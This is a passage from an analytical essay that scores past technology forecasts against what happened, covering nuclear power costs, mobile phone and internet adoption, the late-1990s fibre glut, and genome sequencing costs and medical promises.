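Utilities did revise their estimates during construction, though, and Montgomery and Quirk tabulate the revisions. For plants ordered in 1966 without a turnkey contract, the average estimate was $122 per kilowatt in January 1967, $141 two years later and $188 in January 1971. It rose 54% in four years, while general prices rose about 20%. The AEC's own studies showed a steeper increase. They put the cost of a large plant at about $135 per kilowatt using data from March 1967, $250 in June 1969 and $350 in January 1971. Over the same years,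 the official forecast of nuclear capacity in 1980 stayed at about 150 GW.

Montgomery and Quirk defend the utilities. In 1970 a utility had only a few years of experience with large reactors, and some early plants seemed to have been finished on time and under budget. Coal and coal plants were also getting more expensive. Much of the overrun came from later events, such as the jump in construction wages after 1967 and the environmental rules of the 1970s. This is a reasonable defence of someone choosing between a reactor and a coal plant in 1970, but a weaker one of the AEC's 1972 range for 2000, whose lower end was still eight times too high. By 1971 the AEC had good evidence that costs were rising, though not of how far they would rise.

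Several people had said so publicly:

- Stephen Dunn, president of the National Coal Association, argued in April 1967 that turnkey prices made nuclear power look cheaper than it was. He had an obvious interest, but General Electric's annual report supported him.
- *Resources* called the long-term validity of the cost comparisons "far from assured". It reported that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal utility, had seen its estimate of nuclear costs rise by 15% in a year, which wiped out the advantage over coal.
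- Philip Sporn, the retired head of a large utility, calculated that the cost of building a nuclear unit rose by 20% between 1967 and early 1969. In the article that cites him, Resources also gives an industry survey's forecast of 113 GW for 1980, well below the AEC's but still double the outcome.
- David Comey pointed out in 1974 that the AEC's comparisons assumed plants would run at 80% of capacity, as Science for the People's *The Dollars and Cents of Nuclear Power* recounts. From 1973 to 1987 the American average exceeded 60% in only two years. At 60%, the capital cost of each kilowatt-hour is a third higher than at 80%.

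Some pessimistic forecasts were also wrong. In 1967 a Soviet deputy prime minister reportedly said that his country would build no more nuclear stations because they could not compete, but it went on to build dozens.

### Did politics stop nuclear power?

Defenders of the technology reply that the forecasters understood reactors well enough, and that opponents and regulators then prevented utilities from building them. Lang (2017) makes this argument in the most detail in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*. He examined seven countries that built 58% of the world's power reactors, and found that costs fell quickly at first and then began to rise. In his summary, *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's*, he dates the reversal to 1967 and estimates that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth as much if the early trend had continued. Wagenvoort's thesis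 also lists nuclear energy under "exogenous disruptions".

There is good evidence that regulation mattered. A court ruled in 1971 that the AEC had to consider all the environmental effects of a plant, and by October 1972 the ruling had delayed an estimated 48 plants. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that opponents' interventions, and the rules that resulted from them, were the main cause of cost increases after 1970. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new safety requirements on both finished and unfinished plants. A high nuclear share was still achievable, since France, whose government backed a large programme throughout, got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors by 2000.

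The timing fits the argument less well. The Wilson Quarterly noted that most American pundits dated the country's doubts to Three Mile Island, but orders had already collapsed by then. Reid (1979), reviewing Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian's book *Light Water* that same month, wrote that the boom had gone bust in the mid-1970s because of costs. The book had come out more than a year before the accident. Costs also began rising before the 1971 ruling. Montgomery and Quirk mostly blame the increases up to 1970 on bottlenecks, since manufacturers, builders and licensing staff could not keep up with the orders. Even uncontested applications took 8.7 months to get a construction permit if filed in 1966 and 28.3 months if filed in 1970.

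Lang's starting trend is also doubtful, at least for the United States. The cheapest American plants were the turnkey ones, and their reported costs leave out the roughly $1 billion that the manufacturers absorbed. Some of the early fall in costs was therefore probably a discount. If so, extending the trend for fifty years exaggerates what the industry lost.

Political decisions had helped create the boom. AIER (2026), a paper from a free-market think tank, attributes some of the later overruns to regulators, but also cites the 1957 law that capped liability for accidents and the rules that let utilities earn a return on whatever they invested in plant and equipment. Without political intervention, utilities might have ordered fewer reactors in the 1960s, leaving forecasters less growth to extrapolate from.

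Opposition to reactors also cannot explain most of the error in total electricity capacity. If nuclear power had reached the 40% share that Goodman and Krymm expected, the world would have had about 1,400 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, and their forecast would still have been too high by a factor of 2.6. Lang could answer that very cheap nuclear electricity would have raised demand, but this argument depends on the doubtful cost trend.

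The reply best defends a claim about what reactors could have supplied under more supportive governments. The AEC and the IAEA were forecasting what would be in operation, which depends on permits and public consent as much as on engineering. Goodman and Krymm listed licensing, public attitudes and government commitment among the constraints they could not quantify, but still expected nuclear stations to generate more than half of the world's electricity by 2000.

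## The internet and mobile phones: forecasts from 1980 to 2001

Unlike nuclear forecasters, who cut their numbers year after year, people who forecast the mobile phone market kept raising theirs, and their forecasts were still too low. Some internet forecasts were too high and others too low, sometimes in the same year.

### The 900,000 forecast

The best-known mobile phone forecast is that the United States would have about 900,000 subscribers in 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* repeats the popular account that the consultancy McKinsey gave this number to AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, in 1980. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, put the number at 109.5 million in December 2000, or about 39% of the population. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 120.

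The evidence for this story is thin, and the people who tell it disagree about who made the forecast:

- In August 1993, more than ten years after the event, the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* attributed it to an unnamed consultant.
- Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing in the mid-1990s, credited Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm.
- *McCaw/AT&T History*, a company history, traces it to projections that AT&T filed with the FCC, where the entrepreneur Craig McCaw found them in 1981.
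- A newsletter, So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, names McKinsey but has the firm forecasting the world market. The world had about 740 million subscribers in 2000, so the error factor would be about 800.

Some of these accounts are compatible, since AT&T could have put a consultant's number in its filing. But AT&T was publicly much more optimistic soon afterwards. Time's *Why So Many Are Going Beep!* (1983) reported that the company expected to sign up 1.5 million customers of its own by 1990. The demand was also known at the time. About 50,000 Americans were on waiting lists for the few mobile phones that the older radio systems could handle, and the wait in New York was ten years. In *Statement of Commissioner Joseph R. Fogarty* (1981), Fogarty had already told his fellow FCC commissioners that the need for cellular service was critical.

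AT&T gave up its cellular business when the government broke up the company in 1984. RCR Wireless News' *Robust carrier growth, consolidation has kept marketers busy* (2008) attributes this to the industry's modest expectations. Someone at or near AT&T probably produced the 900,000 figure, but it is much less certain that McKinsey was responsible or that the figure led to any decision.

Motorola, which had built the first handheld mobile phone, made a better documented forecast. A trade magazine printed it in November 1980, and Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* later reported it. Motorola projected 207,399 phones in ten major US markets in 2000, though it is unclear whether this meant subscribers or sales. Time compared the number with subscribers in the whole country, which exaggerates the error. If Motorola meant subscribers, and those ten markets had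 about a quarter of the national total, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 130. Using the same share, the forecast implies about 830,000 phones nationwide, so a forecast of 900,000, whoever made it, would have been unremarkable in 1980.

### Price, weight and coverage

*So What?* gives the reasoning attributed to McKinsey, in wording close to that of an October 1999 article in *The Economist*. Handsets were bulky, batteries ran down quickly, coverage was patchy and calls were expensive, all of which was true. In 1983, according to *Time*, a car phone cost $1,500 to $2,500 and a portable one $3,500 to $4,500, with monthly charges of $150 to $180. The service alone cost about $2,000 a year, nearly a tenth of the median American household's income. At those prices, a market of a few hundred thousand executives and property developers was a sensible estimate.

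The mistake was to assume that the technology's current defects would last for twenty years. By the mid-1990s, according to Sheth and Sisodia, the cheapest portable phones cost less than $100, and many operators gave them away to customers who signed a contract. The weight of a typical phone fell by more than half between 1992 and 1994. Average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $197 in 1985 to about $70. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, described in 1999 how phones had moved from the car to the briefcase, the handbag and the pocket as they became lighter and cheaper.

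More subscribers also meant longer production runs and cheaper handsets, which brought in more subscribers. A forecaster who held the price constant therefore left out one of the main causes of growth.

Some people in the industry did expect this. Alan Reiter, who edited a trade magazine, told Time in 1983 that people would be buying cellular phones instead of extension phones within several years. By January 1991, AT&T had survey results suggesting that over half of American households would be interested in a pocket phone service once such services had been widely available for ten years (AT&T 1991). That was a good guide to 2001, even though AT&T supposedly failed to see the market.

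### Forecasts made after the market took off

The country passed 900,000 subscribers in 1987, thirteen years earlier than the famous forecast had predicted. Later forecasters could work from observed growth, but their forecasts were still too low.

| When and by whom | Forecast | Outcome | Error factor, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1980, attributed to McKinsey | 0.9 million in 2000 | 109.5 million | 120 |
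| 1983, trade association | Up to 3 million in 1990 | 5.3 million | At least 1.8 |
| 1984, an executive at Telephone and Data Systems | Over 2 million by 2000 | 109.5 million | Up to 55 |
| 1992, Arthur D. Little | 30 million in 2002 (North America) | 141 million (US alone) | At least 4.7 |
| 1993, industry analysts | 25 million by 1997 | 55 million | 2.2 |

The 1993 forecast was much closer than the one from 1980, but it covered only four years. The actual number of subscribers was 2.2 times the forecast, which is equivalent to the ratio of actual to forecast subscribers growing by 22% a year. For the 1980 forecast of 900,000, the equivalent rate is 27%. According to a 1999 article reprinted in Hill (2020), *Recapping the first 15 years of cellular*, industry watchers in 1993 joked about the early forecasts while making new ones that were just as bad. The similar annual rates roughly support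 this. The country had about 13 million subscribers in late 1993, so reaching 25 million in four years required growth of only 18% a year. Sheth and Sisodia put growth in 1993 at 46%, and it continued at about 44% a year.

Many of these forecasters assumed a low ceiling. According to Hill, early estimates assumed that only 1% or 2% of people would ever subscribe. The consultancy Arthur D. Little (1992) raised the ceiling to 12% and forecast that cellular growth would almost stop there, with 28.6 million users in 1998 and 30.0 million in 2002. It also expected people to buy other kinds of wireless phone, including short-range handsets that worked only near a base station. Including those, its total for 2002 was about 73 million, too low by a factor of roughly 2. So it underestimated demand for wireless phones much less than its cellular figure suggests, and most of the rest of the error in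 that figure came from assigning too much of the demand to products that lost to cellular phones.

*Forecasting the mobile communications market*, written in the mid-1990s by Kelly, an ITU analyst, gives a reason why people kept placing the ceiling too low. Kelly thought that a decade of forecasts had "consistently underestimated" the market. On an ordinary S-curve the percentage growth rate only falls, but in mobile telephony it fell and then rose again in nearly every country. In the United States it dropped to 32% in 1992 and rebounded the next year, so anyone fitting a curve in 1992 could easily have mistaken the dip for the approach of saturation. The causes of the rebound varied by country. Germany switched to digital networks, the Philippines licensed new competitors, and Swedish shops began selling phones like any other consumer product. None of these causes would have shown up in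 past subscriber numbers.

Forecasts for particular kinds of phone were also sometimes far too high. The short-range service failed in Britain, as Kelly notes, although it did well in Hong Kong. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a satellite phone network that opened in November 1998. It hoped for several hundred thousand customers within about a year, but had roughly 20,000 when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1999.

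### Three sceptics of the internet

The internet was growing even faster. Mark Lottor, who ran the standard survey of internet hosts (computers with their own address on the network), counted 313,000 in October 1990, 4.9 million in January 1995 and 72 million in January 2000, a growth rate of about 80% a year. The number of users worldwide rose from about 3 million in 1990 to roughly 40 million in 1995 and 400 million in 2000. In 1995, when two of the most famous sceptical forecasts appeared, less than 1% of the world's population was online.

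Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a hacker, published his essay in *Newsweek* in February 1995. He denied that an online database would replace the daily newspaper or that a computer network would change how government works, and he mocked the idea that people would buy books and newspapers over the internet. He argued largely by describing the internet as he found it. He had looked for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and got hundreds of files, which took him fifteen minutes to sort through. He wrote that there was no trustworthy way to send money, and that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

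Search engines and secure payments fixed those problems within a few years. Online sales are now about a sixth of American retail, and the circulation of daily newspapers has fallen by well over half. Stoll was more accurate when he complained that the internet was full of unedited material and that software was no substitute for a good teacher. In 2010 he publicly called the essay a howler.

Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, made a forecast that is easier to score because it had a date. He wrote in the trade paper *InfoWorld* in December 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996, because he thought the network could not carry its growing traffic. There were serious failures that year. In August, about 6 million America Online customers lost service for 19 hours, which is at most about 120 million hours of lost use. Metcalfe had been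 looking for a single outage with a billion lost hours. In April 1997, he put his column in a blender with some liquid and ate it in front of a conference audience. He had underestimated how fast engineers could add capacity, whereas Stoll had doubted that people wanted the internet.

The economist Paul Krugman wrote in the magazine *Red Herring* in June 1998 that the internet's growth would slow drastically. He predicted that by 2005 or so it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". Under Metcalfe's law, a network's value rises with the square of the number of users, because the number of possible connections grows at roughly that rate. Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other.

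This is a fair criticism of the law, because people don't have ten times as many friends when a network grows tenfold. But the internet didn't need every possible connection to be valuable, since people also used it to read, shop and work, and the number of users rose about fivefold between 1998 and 2005. Krugman's claim about the economy is harder to judge. American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s and slowed again after about 2004, and economists still disagree about how much the internet contributed, but hardly any of them would now compare its effect to the fax machine's. Krugman has since said that he was trying to be provocative and got it wrong.

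### Were the sceptics typical?

Elon University, in North Carolina, has collected more than 4,000 predictions about the internet from 1990 to 1995. Its best-known contributors include enthusiasts such as Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer George Gilder, who expected networked computers to kill off television. The collection also includes a 1993 prediction by John Malone, who ran a large cable company, of a set-top box that would "control all the communications needs of a household with one device". People did later get a device that handles most of their communications, but it was a phone, so his forecast was wrong about the type of device rather than simply too high or too low.

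A collection like this can't show how often people were too pessimistic, because Elon's researchers catalogued the predictions without scoring them, and people who expected little from the internet had less reason to write about it. Still, Stoll's essay supports the same conclusion. He wrote as a dissenter, answering people who promised online shopping, virtual communities and electronic town meetings. Later readers remember him, as they remember Newcomb on flying machines, because he was so clearly wrong.

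### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, people in the telecommunications industry widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came largely from UUNET, a network operator that the telephone company WorldCom acquired at the end of 1996. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in an April 1998 report. UUNET was in a good position to know, since the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated that WorldCom would control at least half of the internet's backbone, its main long-distance links, if it bought its rival MCI.

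A year contains 3.65 periods of 100 days, so the claim implies annual growth by a factor of

$2^{365/100} \approx 12.6$

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, tested the claimed growth rate in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) by adding up what they could learn about individual networks. They found that traffic was roughly doubling each year, a rate that diverges very quickly from the claimed one.

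| Years of growth | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 158-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 | 2,000-fold | 8-fold |
| 4 | 25,000-fold | 16-fold |

In their later estimates, traffic on American backbones was about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 and 20,000 to 35,000 at the end of 2000, a 13- to 23-fold rise in four years. Extending the 100-day claim over the same period would have given a figure more than 1,000 times too high. That error is larger than the 900,000 forecast's, and it would have built up in a fifth of the time.

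Anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. If it had been true from 1996 to 2000, American internet traffic would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month, or some 300 gigabytes for each of the country's roughly 120 million users. Most of them used telephone modems, which could download only about 18 gigabytes a month even running continuously.

However, the claim had once been nearly right. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic grew almost tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when the web was spreading and commercial operators took over the backbone from the government. Growth then returned to its earlier rate of about doubling each year, but many people kept quoting the 1995–1996 rate as if it were the trend. UUNET's executives also sometimes talked about growth in their network's capacity, which listeners could easily confuse with growth in traffic.

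### Too much fibre

A long-distance cable takes a year or two to plan and lay, so a company's network plans depended heavily on which growth rate it used. If traffic doubled every 100 days, an operator would need 158 times its present capacity in two years, and whatever it built would fill up almost at once. At the real rate, it would need four times its present capacity. Investors who believed the higher rate had little reason to worry that several companies were building along the same routes. Level 3, Qwest, Global Crossing and others laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre. An FCC staff paper, *Telecommunications @ the Millennium*, reported that sales of communications equipment rose by $26 billion, or 24%, between 1997 and 1999.

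Engineers were meanwhile greatly increasing the capacity of each fibre by sending many colours of light down it at once. A contributor to the ITU Telecom ’99 handbook (1999) wrote that this capacity had risen 3,000-fold in six years and was growing faster than traffic, which rises only 64-fold in that time if it doubles annually. At least some people in the industry could therefore see the glut before the crash.

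Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed. By 2002, operators were using only a few percent of the fibre in the ground, according to press estimates. That figure overstates the mistake, since digging the trench is the expensive part and it makes sense to lay spare fibre while the trench is open. But many of the builders had borrowed heavily against revenue that never came. 360networks filed for bankruptcy in June 2001, Global Crossing in January 2002 and WorldCom, which had also been falsifying its accounts, in July 2002.

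The traffic claim was only one cause of this. It made the expansion look cautious, but capital was also cheap, a 1996 law had opened the American market to new competitors, and investors bid up the shares of companies that expanded.

### Adoption, traffic and profit

An operator's revenue is the traffic it carries multiplied by the price it charges. If traffic doubles in a year and competition halves the price, revenue does not grow, and an investor who correctly predicted the traffic can still lose everything. Share prices in early 2000 were in effect forecasts of future profits. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of internet users kept rising. Much of the benefit went to those users, and to later companies that could send video cheaply over fibre that bankrupt operators had paid for.

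Forecasters who were right about an industry could still be badly wrong about which companies would profit and when. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and 2001, and people who bought at the peak waited about ten years to get their money back. They had been far too optimistic about the next two years, though Amazon did better over the next twenty-five than they had expected. Pets.com, which raised money on similar hopes, closed in November 2000.

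Forecasts of the internet's social effects also erred in both directions. Stoll thought no network would change how government works. In February 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Governments have since moved many services online and learned to tax, monitor and censor what people do there.

Forecasts for the mobile internet combined several of these errors. In 1999 the ITU called demand for mobile data "potentially huge" and expected third-generation (3G) networks to create a virtually new industry. Operators agreed, and in April 2000 five of them bid a total of £22.5 billion for British 3G licences. That September The Spectator (2000) called the first internet phones a disaster, with tiny screens, connections four or five times slower than at home, and nothing worth looking at. At the end of 2002 AT&T's former wireless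 division cut its planned 3G launch from thirteen cities to four.

The Spectator's complaints resemble those attributed to McKinsey twenty years earlier, and they were accurate about the phones then on sale. The ITU was right about demand, but most people did not use the internet on a phone until well after Apple released the iPhone in 2007. By then the operators had written off much of what they had paid for their licences, and a large share of the profits went to Apple and Google, neither of which had bid for a licence.

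## Genome sequencing: forecasts of cost and of medical benefit

The operators who bid for 3G licences correctly predicted demand but expected it too early. Defenders of the medical forecasts that accompanied the Human Genome Project say much the same about the benefits those forecasts promised. Forecasts of how quickly and cheaply people could read the genome were mostly too pessimistic.

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases, and sequencing means working out their order. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, but the machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred in a row. Laboratories therefore cut many copies of the DNA into random fragments, read the fragments, and used computers to reconstruct the sequence by matching overlaps. Under the Human Genome Project's standard, a sequence is "finished" when it has almost no gaps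 and at most one error in 10,000 bases.

### The plan of 1990

The project officially began in October 1990. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the plan by NIH and DOE, the two US agencies in charge, budgeted about $200 million a year for about 15 years, or $3 billion in all. Laboratories that routinely sequenced DNA were spending $2 to $5 per finished base. At those rates, the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. One person using one of the best machines could finish about 2,000 bases a day, and would have needed about 4,000 years to finish the genome.

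The agencies aimed to get the cost below 50 cents a base and decided not to attempt a whole human chromosome until then. They were not certain that improving existing methods would be enough, so they also funded research on new ones. Most of the work in the first five years would go into maps, which record the positions of known landmarks along the chromosomes and show where a piece of sequence belongs. The agencies planned to sequence only 10 million bases of human DNA in that time, or 0.3% of the genome.

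### Was the project 1% complete after seven years?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, often uses the Human Genome Project to illustrate exponential growth. In a published talk, Kurzweil (2007) recalled that sceptics were still "going strong" after seven and a half years because the project had finished only 1% of the genome. Doubling 1% seven times gives more than 100%, and he said that was exactly what happened. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007) quotes him as saying that critics at the seven-year mark called the project impossible. In the passage from his 2005 book reproduced in *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, the sceptics are biochemists speaking in 1990, when the project had barely started.

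The project's own counts are not far from his number:

| Date | Human bases sequenced | Share of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| April 1990 | Just over 5 million | 0.2% |
| February 1998 | 84 million | 2.8% |
| June 1998 | Almost 150 million | 5% |
| October 1998 | 180 million | 6% |
| June 2000 | About 700 million | 24% |
| April 2003 | About 2.8 billion | 93% |

The June 1998 figure comes from *The Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1998), the project leader's testimony to Congress. Collins said the share was 10% if nearly finished sequence was also counted. Walgate's *Public or private?* reported the 24% figure from a press conference in London. The share was probably about 2% after seven years and 4% after seven and a half, so the 1% Kurzweil gave in a talk is too low by a factor of 2 to 4.

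His claim of a single smooth exponential fits the data less well. The amount of human sequence grew by about 44% a year between 1990 and February 1998, then roughly doubled every year until 2003. The early rate may be somewhat too low, since much of the 1990 total would not have met the later standard. A forecaster who recognized the early exponential growth and extended it from February 1998 would have predicted about 550 million bases for April 2003, about a fifth of the actual total, because the growth rate rose when the project turned from mapping to sequencing.

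### What the critics said

The best-documented critics of the Human Genome Project thought it was a waste of money. In *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, Utz describes a campaign in early 1990 in which 55 scientists wrote to the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), all objecting to the cost. Several added that most of the genome was junk, or that sequencing it was drudgery that would teach students nothing.

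Martin Rechsteiner, the biochemist who started the campaign, also doubted the schedule. Rechsteiner (1990) asked how anyone knew that the work would take only 15 years, and what people could say if its leaders then announced that they were "only half-finished". In the mid-1980s, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore had estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985. Sequencing took about 18 years, so his estimate was more than five times too long. Like the people who expected mobile phones to stay heavy and expensive, he did not allow for how much the technology would improve.

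There is less evidence that anyone declared failure at the halfway point. Koonin, Block and colleagues (1997), from a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed progress in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project* exactly seven years after it started. They calculated that sequencing capacity had to grow 30- to 100-fold, for instance by doubling every 18 months for seven years, and reported that most observers thought this would take significant advances in technology. The official reviewers were worried, but they were already thinking in terms of exponential growth. American capacity then grew faster than they had said was necessary, from about 50 million bases a year to more than 1,400 million by November 2002.

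In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a rival to the public genome project. They said they would sequence most of the genome in three years, for a tenth of the government's cost. They would skip the mapping, break up the whole genome at once and reassemble it by computer. Seachrist reported that year that Maynard Olson, an adviser to the public project, predicted "catastrophic failure" at the assembly stage. Venter's company, Celera, completed an assembly in June 2000, and Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* concluded that he had proved the sceptics wrong. But Celera had also used the public project's data, so its assembly was not a clean test of Olson's forecast.

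### Why finished sequence was a poor measure

By June 1998 the US government had spent about $1.9 billion on the Human Genome Project, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998), and the world's laboratories had finished 5% of the human sequence. Extending those figures in a straight line gives a total cost of $38 billion and a completion date in the 2140s.

Most of that money had gone into work that is not counted in the amount of finished human sequence. The plan had called for a genetic map with 600 to 1,500 markers, and in September 1994 researchers published one with about 3,000. By October 1998 they had also placed 52,000 physical landmarks on the chromosomes, against a goal of 30,000. The cost of a finished base had fallen to about 50 cents. That was a 20-fold drop from the 1990 cost of $10 that Collins gave Congress, but only a 4- to 10-fold drop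 from the $2 to $5 in the 1990 plan. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998), a press release from the NIH institute that Collins directed, said that production sequencing of human DNA had "begun only recently". A low percentage of finished sequence at that point was therefore roughly what the plan implied.

The planners mostly erred by being too cautious. Their goal for 1993–98 was 80 million bases from all organisms, and laboratories produced about 290 million. Collins said that in projecting five years ahead "we have always done better than we thought we could". The project announced completion in April 2003, about two and a half years ahead of its 15-year schedule, and BioWorld reported that Collins said it was $400 million under budget. The finished sequence covered 99% of the gene-containing regions. A different consortium filled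 in most of the remainder in 2022, so the early finish depended partly on how the project's leaders had defined completion.

### The price of a genome after 2001

NHGRI has published what its sequencing centres have spent per human-sized genome since 2001. The cost fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022, halving every 14 months on average. The figures include labour, equipment and chemicals, but leave out much of the cost of interpreting the result.

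The cost of sequencing a genome fell by about 35% a year from September 2001 to October 2007, when it reached $7.1 million, then dropped to $340,000 within a year. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* attributes the sudden drop to next-generation sequencing. The older method, Sanger sequencing, reads DNA by sorting fragments by length, and a machine could handle at most about a hundred samples at once. The new machines fixed millions of fragments to a surface and photographed all of them as each base was added, so a single run produced far more sequence for the same labour.

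Suppose a forecaster in October 2007 had extended the trend of the previous six years:

| Date | Trend extended from 2007 | NHGRI's figure | Error factor, forecast cost too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | $3.0 million | $70,000 | 43 |
| October 2011 | $1.3 million | $7,700 | 170 |
| October 2015 | $240,000 | $1,250 | 190 |
| May 2022 | $14,000 | $525 | 27 |

The forecaster expected exponential improvement and was still too pessimistic by a factor of 170 after four years. The error later shrank because the cost fell by only about 12% a year from 2015 to 2022. A second forecaster who extended the trend of the previous four years in October 2011 would have expected a genome to cost about a hundredth of a cent in May 2022, which is too low by a factor of nearly 5 million. Farmer and Lafond (2015) apply a statistical model to 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*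 and acknowledge that such breaks in trend occasionally happen.

Attentive people could have foreseen the 2008 drop in cost. The first of the new machines went on sale in 2005, and in May 2007 its maker gave James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, his own genome sequence, which had cost about $1 million. NHGRI's centres were then still paying around $9 million per genome with the old method. The 2008 drop is so sharp partly because the centres switched to the new machines that year.

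The closest thing to a forecast of the break was a funding target. The Scientist's *The long road to a complete human genome* recounts that the $1,000 genome became a goal soon after the project ended. In 2004, NHGRI began funding research meant to bring the cost down to $100,000 in five years and $1,000 in ten. Its centres reached $100,000 on time, in 2009, and $1,000 around 2019, about five years late. The target was much closer to actual costs than an extrapolation of the earlier trend, although NHGRI was funding the work to meet it. Kurzweil described the cost of sequencing as halving every year. Applied to the October 2007 figure, his rule gives a cost 58 times too high in 2011 but only 1.8 times too low in 2022, so it missed the break but did well over the longer period.

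Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* shows that NHGRI's series still ends in 2022. Newer figures come from manufacturers, such as the $80 genome that Ultima Genomics advertised in early 2025, and usually cover little beyond the chemicals. Medical Xpress (April 2010) reported that two companies claimed they could sequence a genome for less than $6,000, when NHGRI's centres were spending about $31,500. The $80 price is evidence that costs have kept falling, but it does not belong on the same curve as NHGRI's figures.

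### Medical forecasts for 2010 and after

In a 1999 lecture published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Collins described an imaginary patient in 2010. John is a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol whose father died young of a heart attack. He sends off a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests. From the results, his doctor can tell him his risk of several common diseases and prescribe preventive drugs to suit his genes.

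The announcement of the draft genome in June 2000 raised expectations further. President Clinton spoke of an "immense, new power to heal", as quoted in Fortune's *The great DNA letdown* (2010). According to WNYC's *The Human Genome Project* (2010), Collins said that in 10 to 15 years the draft would reveal the keys to treating common diseases such as Alzheimer's. Investors put billions of dollars into genomics companies.

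Several journalists reviewed these forecasts in 2010, and most were unimpressed. WNYC called Collins's hope "wildly optimistic". Wade (2010), in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, wrote that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in looking for the roots of common disease. He described a study that tested the main prediction in John's story. Researchers checked whether 101 genetic variants associated with heart disease predicted it among 19,000 women over 12 years. The variants didn't, and asking about family history worked better. John could easily have bought a genetic test in 2010, since companies had been selling them by post for about three years, but his doctor would have learned little from it.

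Discover's *The Human Genome at 10* reported that about 90% of scientists who responded to a poll by the journal *Nature* said the sequencing of human genomes had benefited their research. Collins conceded in *Nature* that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. He also cited Amara's law, under another name.

Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* correctly objected that neither Clinton nor the researchers had promised cures for everyone by 2010, and the 10 to 15 years in Collins's forecast had not yet passed. But Collins had also given a date for his scenario about John, and that forecast was wrong.

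### Were the medical forecasts right but early?

Gulf News' *The triumph of genomic medicine* argues that the *New York Times*, which published Wade's article, judged the project too soon. Between then and the end of 2025, American regulators approved more than a dozen gene therapies for inherited diseases, including Casgevy, which treats sickle-cell disease by editing the patient's own blood stem cells. Early in 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug that they and their colleagues had designed for his particular mutations in about six months. Oncologists routinely sequence some tumours to choose a drug, and sequencing often identifies the cause of a child's undiagnosed illness. Since 2015 there has also been a class of drugs for John's cholesterol, the PCSK9 inhibitors, which grew out of studies of families with unusual cholesterol levels.

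But most of these advances concern rare diseases and cancer, while the famous forecasts were about common diseases and ordinary patients. Casgevy has a list price of $2.2 million and requires chemotherapy. Pfizer withdrew a gene therapy for haemophilia in 2025, less than a year after its American approval, because hardly anyone wanted it. The new Alzheimer's drugs slow the disease modestly. Twenty-seven years after Collins's lecture, ordinary family doctors still do not use a panel of genetic risks to choose preventive drugs. Collins forecast that they would within eleven years, so the change is taking at least 2.4 times as long as he expected.

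The usual defence is that turning a gene into a drug takes decades. This is true, but Collins knew it well. His laboratory had helped to find the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, and when he gave the lecture ten years later, no drug based on that discovery had reached patients. The first arrived in 2012, and one that works for about 90% of patients followed in 2019. Sickle-cell treatments took even longer, although biochemists had identified the single changed amino acid in the faulty protein by 1957. Cheaper sequencing could not have sped up these treatments very much, because reading DNA was not what delayed them.

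Geneticists had also hoped to find a manageable number of variants with substantial effects on common diseases, but the risk of heart disease or diabetes turned out to be spread over hundreds or thousands of variants, most with tiny effects. Peter Attia's *Twenty years of the human genome* concludes that the early predictions showed how little anyone had understood about human genetics. Rechsteiner's objection on this point has held up better than the rest of his case. In his letter, he called the promised impact on major diseases a "specious argument" and noted that researchers had made their main advances against heart disease and cancer without the genome.

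A medical forecast in Kurzweil's 2007 talk shows how poorly the sequencing trend carried over to drugs. He expected that within five to ten years, drugs that block the insulin receptor gene in fat cells would let people eat freely and stay slim. None appeared, and the successful weight-loss drugs, such as semaglutide, came out of research on gut hormones and mostly work by reducing appetite. He also praised torcetrapib, a heart drug that Pfizer was about to test at record expense. By the time the talk appeared in print, Pfizer had abandoned the drug because more patients were dying with it than without it.

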